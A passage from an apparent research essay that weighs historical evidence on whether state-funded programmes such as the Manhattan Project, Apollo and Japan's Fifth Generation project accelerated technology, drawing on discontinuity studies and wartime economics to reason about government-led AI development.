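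The R-7's jump in speed was partly a consequence of the range it needed. The fastest payload before it crossed the Atlantic at 288 knots in 1945, in a Lockheed Constellation, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery*. The R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots. An unpowered missile has to leave at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, as Grace points out, so the first missile with enough range was bound to beat the speed record by a wide margin. Observers who followed rocket speeds could have predicted this years ahead. The large jump in 1919 was also foreseeable, because aircraft had been getting faster than ships for some time before they gained the range to cross without stopping.

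The German army's Paris Gun made its jump by sacrificing other qualities. It could fire a shell about 25 miles up, but the payload was small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could hit nothing smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun had been possible for some time, but nobody had thought it worth building until Germany wanted to frighten Parisians. A state with an unusual aim can break a record this way without advancing the underlying technology much.

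The telegraph is the best hint of what public money might have added. The 1858 cable worked for about a month. The second cable came only in 1866, and most of the delay came from a lack of support after the first failures. Field put in his own money, kept raising more and formed new companies, and Grace thinks his persistence may have brought the cable forward by years. A government willing to keep paying through the failures might also have sped it up, perhaps by more. Government money would hardly have changed the size of the jump, which came from replacing ships with electricity.

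### Smooth progress, with and without public money

Publicly funded technologies don't always advance in jumps. Most particle accelerators, the machines physicists use to smash particles together, depend on government funding. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* (2019) found steady exponential progress, with no jump of more than ten years' progress on any of three performance measures. Governments paid for a long succession of these machines, which may explain why no single one stood far above the trend.

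Progress was smooth in the two AI cases as well. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and the largest jump it highlights was four years' worth, in 2008. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that persuaded many researchers to take up neural networks, was only a few years ahead of earlier entries in the same contest, but this is a weak test because there were just two years of previous results to compare it with. Both cases predate today's language models.

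Any pattern in these jumps may depend on how much people already care about a measure. AI Impacts suggests that when many people want an improvement, they search hard and find plenty of small ones, so progress tends to be smooth. By that reasoning, a state programme is most likely to cause a jump if it suddenly spends heavily on something others have neglected. A government that joined a crowded field, as AI now is, would more likely speed up steady progress than cause a jump. But Grace lists it as an open question whether trends jump less often when people work harder on them.

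### Why the sample cannot settle the matter

The trends in the study are far from a random sample, so its rates are at most a loose upper bound. Suggestions for trends came from social media, an AI Impacts bounty, and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes, and about 50 of them remain unexamined.

Ten events are also a small sample. Grace would not be surprised if corrections changed one or two entries on the list, but would be surprised if they changed more than three. If the two clearest military cases dropped out, the state's undisputed share would fall from three in ten to one in eight.

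The larger obstacle is that nobody has counted how many of the trends and records that did not jump were state-funded. AI Impacts did not test for state funding, and the number of state-funded jumps means little without that comparison. If states had paid for half of all the record-breaking projects in the 38 trends, three state-funded jumps in ten would suggest that public money makes jumps less likely. If states had paid for only a tenth, the same result would suggest the opposite.

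### The 35 American innovations

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, a paper from a forecasting workshop, counts sponsors for technologies of every kind, including those that did not jump. The workshop's organisers applied a strict test to 35 past American innovations, requiring that the government both control the development and acquire the result.

| Class | How the organisers chose the cases | Led by the US government |
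|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Cost more than 0.1% of US GDP in the years they ran | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering goals | Feasible technologies that a serious field was openly trying to build | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | Wide use and large effects across the economy | 40% |
| Past AI developments | US models with over 1,000 citations that Epoch AI considers historically significant | 23% |

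The classes are small. To produce these percentages, they must have at least 9, 8, 7, 5 and 13 members. That adds up to 42, so some of the 35 innovations must belong to more than one class. If there are only nine megaprojects, changing the verdict on one would move the share by 11 percentage points. The organisers also left out technologies that several countries developed together, including the Human Genome Project.

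The organisers built a tool that combines the five classes to estimate the chance that the government would lead the development of an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Weighting the classes equally gives 59%, with a 90% range from 21% to 88%.

The figure for megaprojects is probably the least useful guide to AI. For most of history, only governments could easily spend 0.1% of GDP a year (about $20 billion in 2020) on one project, so the definition nearly guaranteed a high government share. Large technology companies now plan capital spending many times that amount, so the size of an AI project is a poor guide to who will run it.

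The list leaves out failed attempts, so none of these shares is a success rate. Suppose the list has nine megaprojects, seven led by the government and two by firms. If the government had started 70 such projects and firms 4, the success rates would be 10% for the government and 50% for firms. If the government had started 8 and firms 40, the rates would be 87.5% and 5%. In both cases, the government would have led 78% of the successes.

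Lists of successes are especially likely to omit programmes that ended quietly. The American machine-intelligence programme of 1983 to 1993, which Levin and Maas judged premature, could be counted among past AI developments only if researchers still cite one of its individual systems.

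## Case histories of state programmes that succeeded and failed

Lists of inventions leave out programmes that produced none, but case histories can include them. The Manhattan Project and Apollo reached their goals. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, the US Strategic Computing Initiative and the Soviet microelectronics centre at Zelenograd fell well short of theirs. In all five cases, the government was trying to match or overtake a rival and had capable scientists and engineers.

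### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942. Physicists already knew that a splitting uranium atom releases energy and particles that can split more atoms, and they had rough estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need. They had not yet made the reaction sustain itself. A team in Chicago did that in December 1942, the month Roosevelt gave final approval. The first test followed in July 1945.

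The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. At its peak, the project took 0.4% of GDP and 1% of federal spending. Officials had originally estimated $148 million for work from 1942 to 1944. The final cost was roughly 15 times that estimate, though it covers a longer period, and the bomb arrived more than half a year late.

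Little of the Manhattan Project's money paid for science. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* attributes about 80% of the spending to the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, and only 4% to Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists designed the bomb. Oak Ridge enriched uranium, and Hanford made plutonium as an alternative fuel because nobody could be sure that either plant would produce enough. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project, and a wartime priority rating, which Berg and Ho mention, let it take scarce supplies ahead of other users.

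Paying for both uranium and plutonium turned out to matter. In 1944 the Los Alamos scientists found that Hanford's plutonium would not work in the simple design they had planned, which fired one piece of fuel into another like a shell from a gun. They had to develop a way of crushing a ball of plutonium with precisely shaped explosives. If they had failed, the uranium bomb would still have been available. At Oak Ridge, engineers ended up combining the competing enrichment methods, passing uranium through one process after another.

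Hardly anyone outside the project could question the cost. General Leslie Groves, who managed it, wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about it or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding, though they knew almost nothing about the work. This secrecy also explains much of the world's surprise in August 1945.

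Levin and Maas treat the Manhattan Project as a model of a sprint that cuts a path of a decade or more to about three and a half years, which implies that it brought the bomb forward by at least six years. This is only a rule of thumb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, but its spies had obtained American designs, so that date doesn't show how long a country would have taken without the American project. Wartime Germany gives a better hint. Its chemists had discovered fission, but in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, the work stayed small, and Germany never came close to a weapon. The Manhattan Project therefore seems likely to have brought the bomb forward by several years, though nobody can say how many.

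Some of the project's gains did not last. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its expensive infrastructure decayed after the war and the American nuclear programme languished until the late 1940s.

### Apollo

In 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first human into space, the US Congress agreed to pay for a Moon landing. Engineers could already calculate how much thrust and fuel the trip would take. But the United States had barely begun human spaceflight, and nobody had joined two spacecraft in orbit.

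NASA chose its route to the Moon mainly by calculation. It compared flying one enormous rocket straight to the surface, assembling a ship in Earth orbit, and sending down a small lander that would return to a mother ship in lunar orbit. In 1962 it chose the separate lander, which made each mission light enough to launch on a single Saturn V rocket. NASA could reject the other two designs on paper because the physics of spaceflight was reliable enough to compare them in advance. This was much cheaper than building several plants to learn which would work, as the Manhattan Project had to do.

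The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's total cost from 1960 to 1973 at $19.4 billion, or about $98 billion in 2008 prices. The Saturn V rockets took a third of that, the command and service modules $3.7 billion and the landers $2.2 billion. In the peak year, 1966, Apollo accounted for 2.2% of federal spending and 0.4% of GDP. Berg and Ho's figure of about 0.8% of GDP covers all of NASA, not just Apollo. Even so, it looks a little high, because the Research Service's budget numbers imply about 0.6% for the agency.

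NASA also spent money to save time. It flew all three stages of the Saturn V together on the rocket's first test in 1967, although the cautious practice was to add one working stage at a time, and it sent a crew round the Moon on the third flight. Astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, about eight years after Congress agreed to fund the programme. Five more landings followed, the last in December 1972.

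Without Apollo, a Moon landing would probably have come decades later, if at all. The Soviet Union also had a lunar programme, but its N1 rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972, and nobody has walked on the Moon since the last Apollo crew left. Apollo may therefore be the most effective of the five programmes, measured by how many years it brought a technology forward. Much of that gain came from how little anyone else wanted the capability, so Apollo is weak evidence of how much a state programme could speed up a technology that many firms are already pursuing.

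Apollo was also unusually public for a crash programme. President Kennedy announced its goal and deadline in 1961, so the 1969 landing surprised few people who had followed the programme.

### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's government had reason for confidence when it launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, because a state-organised research association for computer chips, which ended in 1980, had helped Japanese manufacturers catch up with foreign rivals. This time the government wanted original research. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the plan as a multibillion-dollar campaign, comparable to the Moon landing, to build a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands.

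The technical programme was narrower. A new research institute, ICOT, ran the project. Its *Aim of the Project* identifies logical inference from stored knowledge as the central task of future computing. ICOT chose *logic programming*, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given the facts that Ada is Ben's mother and Ben is Cleo's father, and a rule defining grandmothers, such a program can infer that Ada is Cleo's grandmother. ICOT planned to build computers with hundreds of processors that could follow many such chains of reasoning at once.

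Japan's Fifth Generation project had a modest budget. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and a staff of about 100 young engineers. Spending averaged between 0.001% and 0.002% of Japan's GDP a year over 11 years. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP at its peak was at least 200 times larger.

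The computer manufacturers lent their engineers to ICOT, usually for a few years at a time. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, managers divided the work into three stages and planned each in detail only after seeing the results of the previous one. They began with machines that drew one inference at a time, moved on to parallel machines, and spent the last stage on software and applications. The IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's computing society, lists five models of the parallel machine, one of them with 512 processors.

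In *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project*, Feigenbaum and Shrobe (1993) found that the project's system could draw 150 million logical inferences a second, within the planned range, and rated its software for parallel machines as excellent. Edward Feigenbaum had co-written a 1983 book urging Americans to take the Japanese challenge seriously, so he was not a hostile outsider. But the applications never got beyond demonstrations. The manufacturers became disenchanted, partly because the project relied entirely on an unusual programming language and partly because it had produced little that their customers could use.

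ICOT's own evaluators were kinder. Shapiro (1992), a logic programming researcher invited to ICOT's final conference, compared the evaluation workshop to psychological warfare, with one colleague after another praising the project and urging two ministry officials to extend ICOT. He nevertheless agreed with much of what they said. He thought that the project had reached its technical goals, but that its applications had shown only that the approach was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives. Most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and some called the hardware spending a mistake. The software ran only on ICOT's own machines, so few outsiders could try it.

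In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire called the project's scientific success indisputable. But he had expected the technology to be in use by the end, and he found few real applications and no direct effect on the manufacturers. Gallaire acknowledged that he had directed a similar laboratory for three European computer companies.

In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged the project an outstanding success as science. He conceded that it would count as a "total failure" if judged by its economic effect so far, but he thought that an unfair test of basic research. He had shared the vision of the project's director since 1979. Bibel and the other evaluators knew the field well enough to judge the technical work, but most of them belonged to the community that stood to gain from further funding.

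Journalists judged Japan's Fifth Generation project against its publicity. In June 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced the technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. In the story, which Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics who had once called the team reckless were now attacking it for falling short of its grand goals.

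Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, replied to such criticism that industrial competitiveness had never been the aim. They argued that the government set out to fund basic research for the benefit of the international community, and succeeded. Their account covers only the half of the 1982 plan that the project fulfilled. Shapiro's report of that year recorded the research aim, but also gave the ultimate goal as integrated systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade".

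The project contributed more through the people it trained than through its products. The *New York Times* story credited it with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands, in advanced computer science. In *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research* (1997), Odagiri and colleagues argued that a temporary institute staffed by borrowed researchers suited a country where researchers seldom changed employers, and that the project's most important result was the spread of knowledge to others. They still doubted that the project was a model for later ones.

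The project had hardly affected Japanese firms' products, so they would probably have sold much the same computers in 1992 without it. ICOT was right that parallel computing would become important to AI, but the parallel machines that now train AI models descend from graphics chips that companies developed for video games, not from inference machines.

### Strategic Computing and Alvey

Japan's Fifth Generation project had its quickest effect on foreign governments. Treleaven recalled in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project* that European companies and universities had hardly worked together before the Japanese announcement, and its main effect abroad was to change how governments organised research. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, which paid companies and universities to work together on advanced computing. American companies formed a research consortium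 in Texas.

The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, partly in response to Japan. Levin and Maas judged this machine-intelligence programme premature. It cost $100 million a year, roughly 0.002% of American GDP. They describe it as a pursuit of what people would now call AGI, but DARPA's declared targets were more specific: a self-driving military vehicle, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle.

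The history of driverless vehicles supports Levin and Maas's judgement. In 2004, more than ten years after the programme had ended, DARPA held a desert race for such vehicles and none finished. Five finished the 2005 race.

The agency could nonetheless point to useful results. It had paid for early computers with thousands of processors, such as the Connection Machine. Its AI funding also produced DART, a program that helped the US military plan the movement of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA later claimed that DART alone had repaid 30 years of its spending on AI, but it was judging its own programme and assumed that nobody would have written similar logistics software without its money.

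### Zelenograd

The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev backed a new city on the edge of Moscow, Zelenograd, as a counterpart to Silicon Valley. Frey says that the Soviet Union invested considerably in computing, though he gives no figure, and that it had no shortage of scientific talent. Officials in Moscow directed the work in Zelenograd, whereas engineers in California moved between start-ups that were all trying different things. The Soviet Union never caught up in computing, and it collapsed just as the computer revolution took off.

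Zelenograd fits poorly with Frey's wider theory that central direction suits countries that are catching up and fails at the frontier. American firms had already shown that integrated circuits worked and sold, so by his theory the city should have had a good chance. The most likely reason it failed is that the frontier kept moving. A steelworks ten years behind the best foreign plants still makes useful steel, but few customers would choose chips from a factory ten years behind.

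Frey's comparison cannot separate the effect of central control from the other differences between Moscow and California. For example, Western governments restricted sales of advanced equipment to the Soviet Union, and Soviet factories had no mass market in which customers could reject poor chips. Soviet industry might have been further behind without Zelenograd, but Zelenograd did not advance the world frontier, so it produced no capability gains in that sense.

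### Explanation or label

Levin and Maas's runway idea appears to fit most of these outcomes. But it risks being circular, because anyone can say afterwards that a successful programme must have been on the runway. To test it, a forecaster would have to establish what people could have known when each programme began.

| Programme | Could planners list the remaining problems at the start? | Public cost a year, as a share of GDP | Fast-moving commercial rival? | Result |
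|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Mostly | 0.4% at peak | No | Bomb in 1945 |
| Apollo | Yes | 0.4% at peak | No | Moon landing in 1969 |
| Fifth Generation | For the machines, but not for intelligent applications | 0.001% to 0.002% on average | Yes | Machines as planned, few users |
| Strategic Computing | No | About 0.002% | Yes | Some useful tools, main goals missed |
| Zelenograd | Yes, from foreign examples | Unknown | Yes, abroad | Never caught up |

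Even the atomic bomb was less well planned than it looks in hindsight. Levin and Maas list explosive lenses, the precisely shaped charges used in the plutonium bomb, among the sub-problems on the project's roadmap, but Los Alamos learned only in 1944 that its plutonium bomb could not work without such a method. The project succeeded partly because it had the money and the alternative fuel to survive what the 1942 plan had missed.

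The Fifth Generation is harder to classify. ICOT's managers could list their sub-problems, schedule them in stages and solve them roughly on time, which is what Levin and Maas expect on a runway. But solving them did not produce a machine that could think and talk, because some of the promised abilities depended on problems that were not on the list.

A state programme may need to work on problems known to be solvable, but this does not guarantee success. The Soviet microelectronics centre at Zelenograd failed even though American firms were solving the remaining problems in chipmaking every year. The Soviet lunar programme also failed, though it faced the same physics as Apollo.

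The 1980s undermine one of Levin and Maas's signs of a runway, that well-informed governments and companies begin to act as if the goal were close. Japan, the United States and Britain all did so within about two years early in the decade, but they were largely reacting to one another. Their programmes together were therefore little more evidence that the goal was close than Japan's alone.

A more useful sign of whether a programme will succeed is whether its planners can say how a quantity they control relates to the final goal. In 1942 physicists could relate kilograms of enriched uranium to the size of an explosion, if only roughly. In 1961 engineers could relate a rocket's thrust to a landing on the Moon. ICOT could relate the number of processors to inferences per second, and it met its target for inferences per second, but nobody could say how many a computer would need to hold a conversation.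 This difference was visible at the time, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

### Budgets, customers and the computer market

Budget size explains the results about as well as the runway does. The two programmes that worked cost 0.4% of GDP at their peaks, and the two computing programmes with known budgets cost about a two-hundredth of that or less. Perhaps Japan and DARPA spent too little. Germany's small wartime atomic effort also suggests that budget mattered, because its scientists started from much the same physics as the Americans. But this evidence is weak, since Germany had driven out many of its best physicists.

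Cases outside the usual five weaken the argument from budgets. By Levin and Maas's figures, the Human Genome Project, which determined the full sequence of human DNA, cost about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars for 13 years. That is a few thousandths of 1% of American GDP, close to what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing, and several countries shared the cost. The project succeeded on this small budget because its sponsors could measure how much DNA remained to be read and estimate what each stretch would cost.

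American energy research had a large budget after the oil crises of the 1970s, but most observers have judged it less successful than the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the Department of Energy's programmes averaged $7 billion a year in 2008 prices from 1975 to 1980. That equals Apollo's annual average and exceeds the Manhattan Project's $4 billion, although energy research took a much smaller share of the economy, which had grown. One of its best-known ventures, a public corporation to support large synthetic fuel plants, closed in 1986 after oil prices had fallen.

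The Research Service's explanation is that energy research lacked a single goal and a guaranteed customer. Officials wanted energy sources that were varied, clean and profitable for companies, and these aims sometimes conflicted. The atomic bomb did not have to be profitable. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes American and British researchers who made a similar point in 2010, that both projects served one government customer and did not depend on public adoption.

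The lack of a committed customer helps explain the Fifth Generation's failure, since its manufacturers were free to ignore what ICOT had built, and did. Shapiro attributed the weakness of its applications to the artificial setting in which ICOT's staff wrote them, and argued that people who need a program should develop it. But Strategic Computing had a single customer, the US military, which badly wanted the results, and DARPA still missed its main goals. A guaranteed buyer can accept high prices and poor reliability, but the programme will still fall short if the science it needs doesn't exist.

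Rivalry between states does little to explain why some programmes succeeded and others failed, because all five governments had a rival in mind. Competition within a country is a more promising explanation, and Frey relies on it when he contrasts Silicon Valley with Zelenograd. The race to the Moon does not fit his account. Soviet design bureaus competed with one another for the lunar programme and split its resources, while NASA chose one plan and kept to it. NASA had less to gain from competing teams because it had settled on its approach by 1962.

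Unlike the successes, all three shortfalls were in computing, where private companies were improving their products very quickly. The *New York Times* story mainly attributed the Fifth Generation's shortfall to this, arguing that a path that looked wise in 1982 was at odds with the industry's direction by 1992. Japan's willingness to stick to a long-term plan, usually an advantage, had worked against it.

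A special-purpose computer can lose its advantage quickly as ordinary computers improve. Suppose a state laboratory starts designing a computer that will be ten times faster at its task than the ordinary ones then available, and ordinary computers double in speed every two years. The advantage disappears in less than seven years unless the laboratory improves its machine at the same rate. If the design takes five years, the machine will be ahead for less than two. The Manhattan Project and Apollo did not face this problem, because no company was making better atomic bombs or Moon rockets each year.

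The computing cases suggest that a state programme adds least where it builds its own alternative to a fast-moving commercial technology. They are weaker evidence about governments that buy the commercial technology in bulk or take control of the firms that make it, because none of the five programmes did either. Japan and DARPA also chose computing because they thought it was about to transform industry and war, so their programmes differed from the other two in ambition as well as in market, and either difference could help explain the pattern.

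### Five cases and many explanations

Several explanations can fit two successes and three shortfalls equally well. Apollo and the Manhattan Project both had clear physical goals, large budgets, a government customer and no commercial rival. The programmes that fell short lacked at least one of these, and usually several. More detail about the five programmes cannot show which difference mattered most. That requires further cases in which the factors occur separately, such as the Human Genome Project, which had a clear goal but a small budget.

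The programmes people cite are also chosen partly for their fame. Gross and Sampat point out in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that the Manhattan Project was one of dozens of American research programmes in the Second World War. The government's Office of Scientific Research and Development began the atomic work and managed the wider effort, yet people who call for a new wartime-style programme often cite only the bomb project, the most spectacular of the group. Gross and Sampat think the Office still offers useful lessons, especially for emergencies, but they warn against generalising too far from the war.

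The failures on the list are famous too. People remember the Fifth Generation because it alarmed Americans in 1982, and Zelenograd because it is easy to compare with Silicon Valley. A forecaster therefore cannot apply the success rate among these five cases to the next programme a state announces.

Judgments of a programme also depend on when they are made. In 1992 Bibel expected the Fifth Generation to have an enormous economic impact in the long run. Evaluators at the time could have called it a success by accepting his forecast, or a failure by counting only sales, although its defenders described the ten years of work as basic research. Apollo and the atomic bomb avoided this dispute because a landing and an explosion showed immediately that they had worked.

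What would have happened without these programmes is just as uncertain. The number of years the Manhattan Project gained depends on how long a peacetime government would have waited, and the value of ICOT's training depends on what its young engineers would have done instead. To estimate such effects rather than guess at them, economists compare places, firms or fields that received different amounts of public money for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

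## Natural experiments from the Second World War and the space race

When a government buys more of something that is already getting cheaper, it is hard to tell whether the purchases lowered the price or the lower price encouraged the purchases. Wars and superpower rivalry help economists separate the two by providing *natural experiments*, in which military need drives the spending. Between 1940 and 1942, American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold because of Germany and Japan, rather than because tanks had become cheaper. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress paid for a space programme that it is unlikely to have funded on that scale otherwise.

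These experiments are imperfect because officials still chose which companies and laboratories got the money and usually picked good ones. The studies differ mainly in how they remove the effect of that choice.

### What state orders do to costs

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building a particular aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this an *experience curve*, or Wright's law. Unit cost is proportional to Z^(−b), where Z is the number of units ever made, so each doubling of Z lowers cost by 1 − 2^(−b) (*Wright meets Markowitz*, 2017). If b is 0.3, cost falls by 19% per doubling.

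Each doubling is of the total number ever made, so doublings come quickly for a new product and slowly for an old one. American factories had made about 60,000 aircraft before the war and made about 300,000 during it, which is roughly two and a half doublings in five years. No government could have achieved as many doublings for boots in that time, because so many pairs had already been made.

The experience curve is a popular argument for subsidies because it suggests that if the state buys enough of a product, its price will fall until it sells without help. This assumes that output drives cost down. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses a model by the economist William Nordhaus to show that this assumption can be misleading. Suppose a product's cost falls by 5% a year because of general progress in materials, and experience contributes nothing.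 Customers buy 1% more for each 1% fall in price, and rising incomes add another 5% a year to sales. Output then grows by about 10% a year while cost falls by 5%. An analyst who plotted cost against total output would find an exponent of 0.5, or a 29% fall per doubling. A government that doubled output because of that figure would not make the cost fall any faster.

Lafond and colleagues therefore split the fall in cost into two parts:

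cost = c₀ × Z^(−b) × e^(−at)

Here c₀ is a constant, t is time in months, b is the effect of experience, and a is the rate at which cost falls regardless of how many units the factories make. In peacetime, a and b are very hard to estimate separately because output usually grows steadily. Total output then rises along with time, and either could explain the falling cost.

War production broke that link. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month in September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour hours per car kept falling. Price also had little effect on demand. In 1940 price was one of the government's criteria for placing contracts, but by March 1942 officials had dropped it and put speed of delivery first.

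Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of records, partly from Ford's archives and a formerly classified handbook of munitions costs:

| Records | Coverage | Exponent b | Fall in cost per doubling | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per unit | 152 monthly series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 0.217 | 14% | 33% |
| Unit costs early and late in the war | 523 military products | 0.055 | 4% | 60% |
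| Contract prices | 7 branches of the War Department | 0.106 | 7% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) attributes roughly half of the fall in costs to experience and half to the time trend, as did an earlier version of the paper. All three exponents are well below 0.3. Without the time trend, the labour records gave an exponent of 0.33, close to Wright's original figure, so part of his curve may reflect the passage of time rather than experience.

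This changes a forecaster's estimate of how many years a programme brings progress forward. Suppose a new battery's cost falls by 5% a year on the time trend, b is 0.1, and cumulative output doubles every two years. Government orders then fit six years of production into two. After those two years, the battery costs a little over a quarter less than at the start. Without the orders, it would have taken about 3.6 years to reach that price, so the programme gained about 1.6 years. An analyst who attributed all of the earlier fall in cost to experience would have predicted a gain of four years.

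The half-and-half split is fairly rough. Under other assumptions about how much factories had produced before the war, the trend's share rose to as much as about 70%. When the researchers let each branch of the War Department have its own trend, the estimated effect of experience on contract prices vanished, although the new estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original one. Price changes also varied a lot by product, and the prices paid by the Quartermaster Corps, which bought clothing and other common goods, went up.

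The time trend includes every improvement that did not depend on a product's own output, such as new machinery and federally funded research. Mobilisation paid for much of this, so the trend should not be read as progress that would have happened without the war. In the labour records, the trend is more than 2% a month, which would be unusually fast in peacetime. The state may therefore deserve credit for more than the experience term, although these data can't show how much more.

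### Factories under pressure

The Army could still send its orders to the factories that were improving fastest. Ilzetzki (2023), in *Learning by Necessity*, found clear signs of this in the aircraft industry. Production lines with more experience had already been more productive the year before, so at least part of the usual learning curve arises because more productive lines received more orders and therefore gained more experience.

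Ilzetzki used commanders' choices between broad types of aircraft to find changes in orders that were unrelated to a plant's own efficiency. For example, after 60 of 376 bombers were lost in a raid on the German town of Schweinfurt in August 1943, the view that bombers needed fighter escorts became entrenched, and fighter plants got more work. He predicted each production line's orders from the number of aircraft of the same broad type that all the other plants were building that month. His records cover 61 plants making 83 models.

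A 1% rise in demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. If the same ratio held for much larger orders, a plant whose orders doubled would make about 26% more with the same labour and floor space. The estimate has changed between drafts and was 0.2% in Ilzetzki's 2021 slides.

Plants that were already running their buildings for more hours a week, and so had less spare capacity, gained 60% more in output per hour than other plants from the same rise in demand, and twice as much in total factor productivity. Managers without spare shifts to meet new orders had to find better methods. They replaced near-handmade assembly with production lines, subcontracted work and did more to reduce absence.

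These results seem to conflict with Goolsbee's finding that some federal research money went to higher pay for scarce scientists. The wartime government froze wages at their March 1942 levels and had to approve any increase, so aircraft firms could not freely bid against one another for workers. Factories could also copy the mass production methods that carmakers had used for decades, but copying cannot make up for a shortage of researchers when the problem is still unsolved.

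Ilzetzki disagrees with Lafond and colleagues about what drives the improvement. Lafond and colleagues found that current output hardly mattered once they allowed for accumulated experience. Ilzetzki found nearly the reverse, with the effect of experience fading quickly once he allowed for current output. He warns, however, that the two rise and fall together too closely for him to reject learning by doing. If experience is the cause, costs should stay low after a programme ends and the orders stop. Managers may have little reason to go on improving after that point if the cause is pressure to produce, though methods they have already adopted could survive.

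The production drive surprised some well-informed people. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country lacked the capacity to build them. In 1944 alone the industry built about twice that many. Between 1942 and 1945 hours worked and floor space each grew by a factor of roughly 2.5, while the number of aircraft produced grew by a factor of 3.5. Most of the surprise therefore came from the scale of the effort, and the rest from better methods.

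### Where Americans invented, and what

The wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for new technology directly, whereas learning to build bombers more cheaply does not necessarily advance the technological frontier. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) collects records of all the office's contracts, which numbered more than 2,200 and were worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

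"America, Jump-Started" (Gross and Sampat, 2023) divides the United States into clusters, each consisting of one technology in one county, and measures the share of each cluster's 1940s patents that the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development funded. Heavily funded and unfunded clusters had followed similar patenting trends before the war. By 1970, the most heavily funded clusters produced 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. Across all clusters, doubling the share funded by the Office was associated with 20% more patenting by 1960 and 30% more by 1970.

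The most extreme case is Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Electronics patenting there rose almost thirtyfold during the war and fell back soon after it. It then grew rapidly again, reaching ten times its pre-war level by 1960. A forecaster judging the programme in about 1948 would have missed most of its effect.

Much of the later growth came from newcomers, including companies that moved in. Patents that built directly on the Office's inventions do not account for it, and neither do patents by the people and firms that had worked for the Office. Later federal money helped, but Gross and Sampat find that the growth did not depend on it. They also find more new firms and more jobs in the industries related to the funded research.

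American invention as a whole also shifted towards electronics and communications, and after the war American patenting in the funded technologies rose sharply relative to foreign patenting in the same fields. Some of that gap may reflect wartime damage in Europe and Japan. The similar pre-war trends also don't rule out that the Office, which sought out the best physicists, picked places where electronics was about to boom anyway. Selection alone seems unlikely to explain a 40% rise that lasted 25 years, but it could explain part of it.

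Military research funding can also increase private research spending. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied industries across rich countries, and firms in France, using changes in defence research budgets that had little to do with an industry's prospects. They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by roughly 5%. Firms hired more researchers and did not merely pay them more, a more hopeful result than Goolsbee's. The extra spending also encouraged private research in the same industry abroad, so a government that funds research to get ahead also helps its competitors catch up.

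### Modest gains from the Moon

During the race to the Moon, NASA's budget for 1966 alone was about six times what the Office spent on contracts in the whole war, after adjusting for inflation. Politicians often cite the Moon landing as proof that such spending pays for itself by creating new industries.

NASA tended to hire firms that were already good at space technology and might have grown anyway. To account for this, Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, used the CIA's declassified assessments of the Soviet space programme to list the technologies that a race to the Moon required. They then searched American patents from before 1958 for those technologies and identified the counties and industries that had already specialised in them.

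A county's match with Soviet needs depended only on what its inventors happened to be working on before Sputnik, so it could not reflect NASA's preferences or a senator's lobbying. Kantor and Whalley followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. Before the space race, the matching counties and industries had followed almost the same trend as the others.

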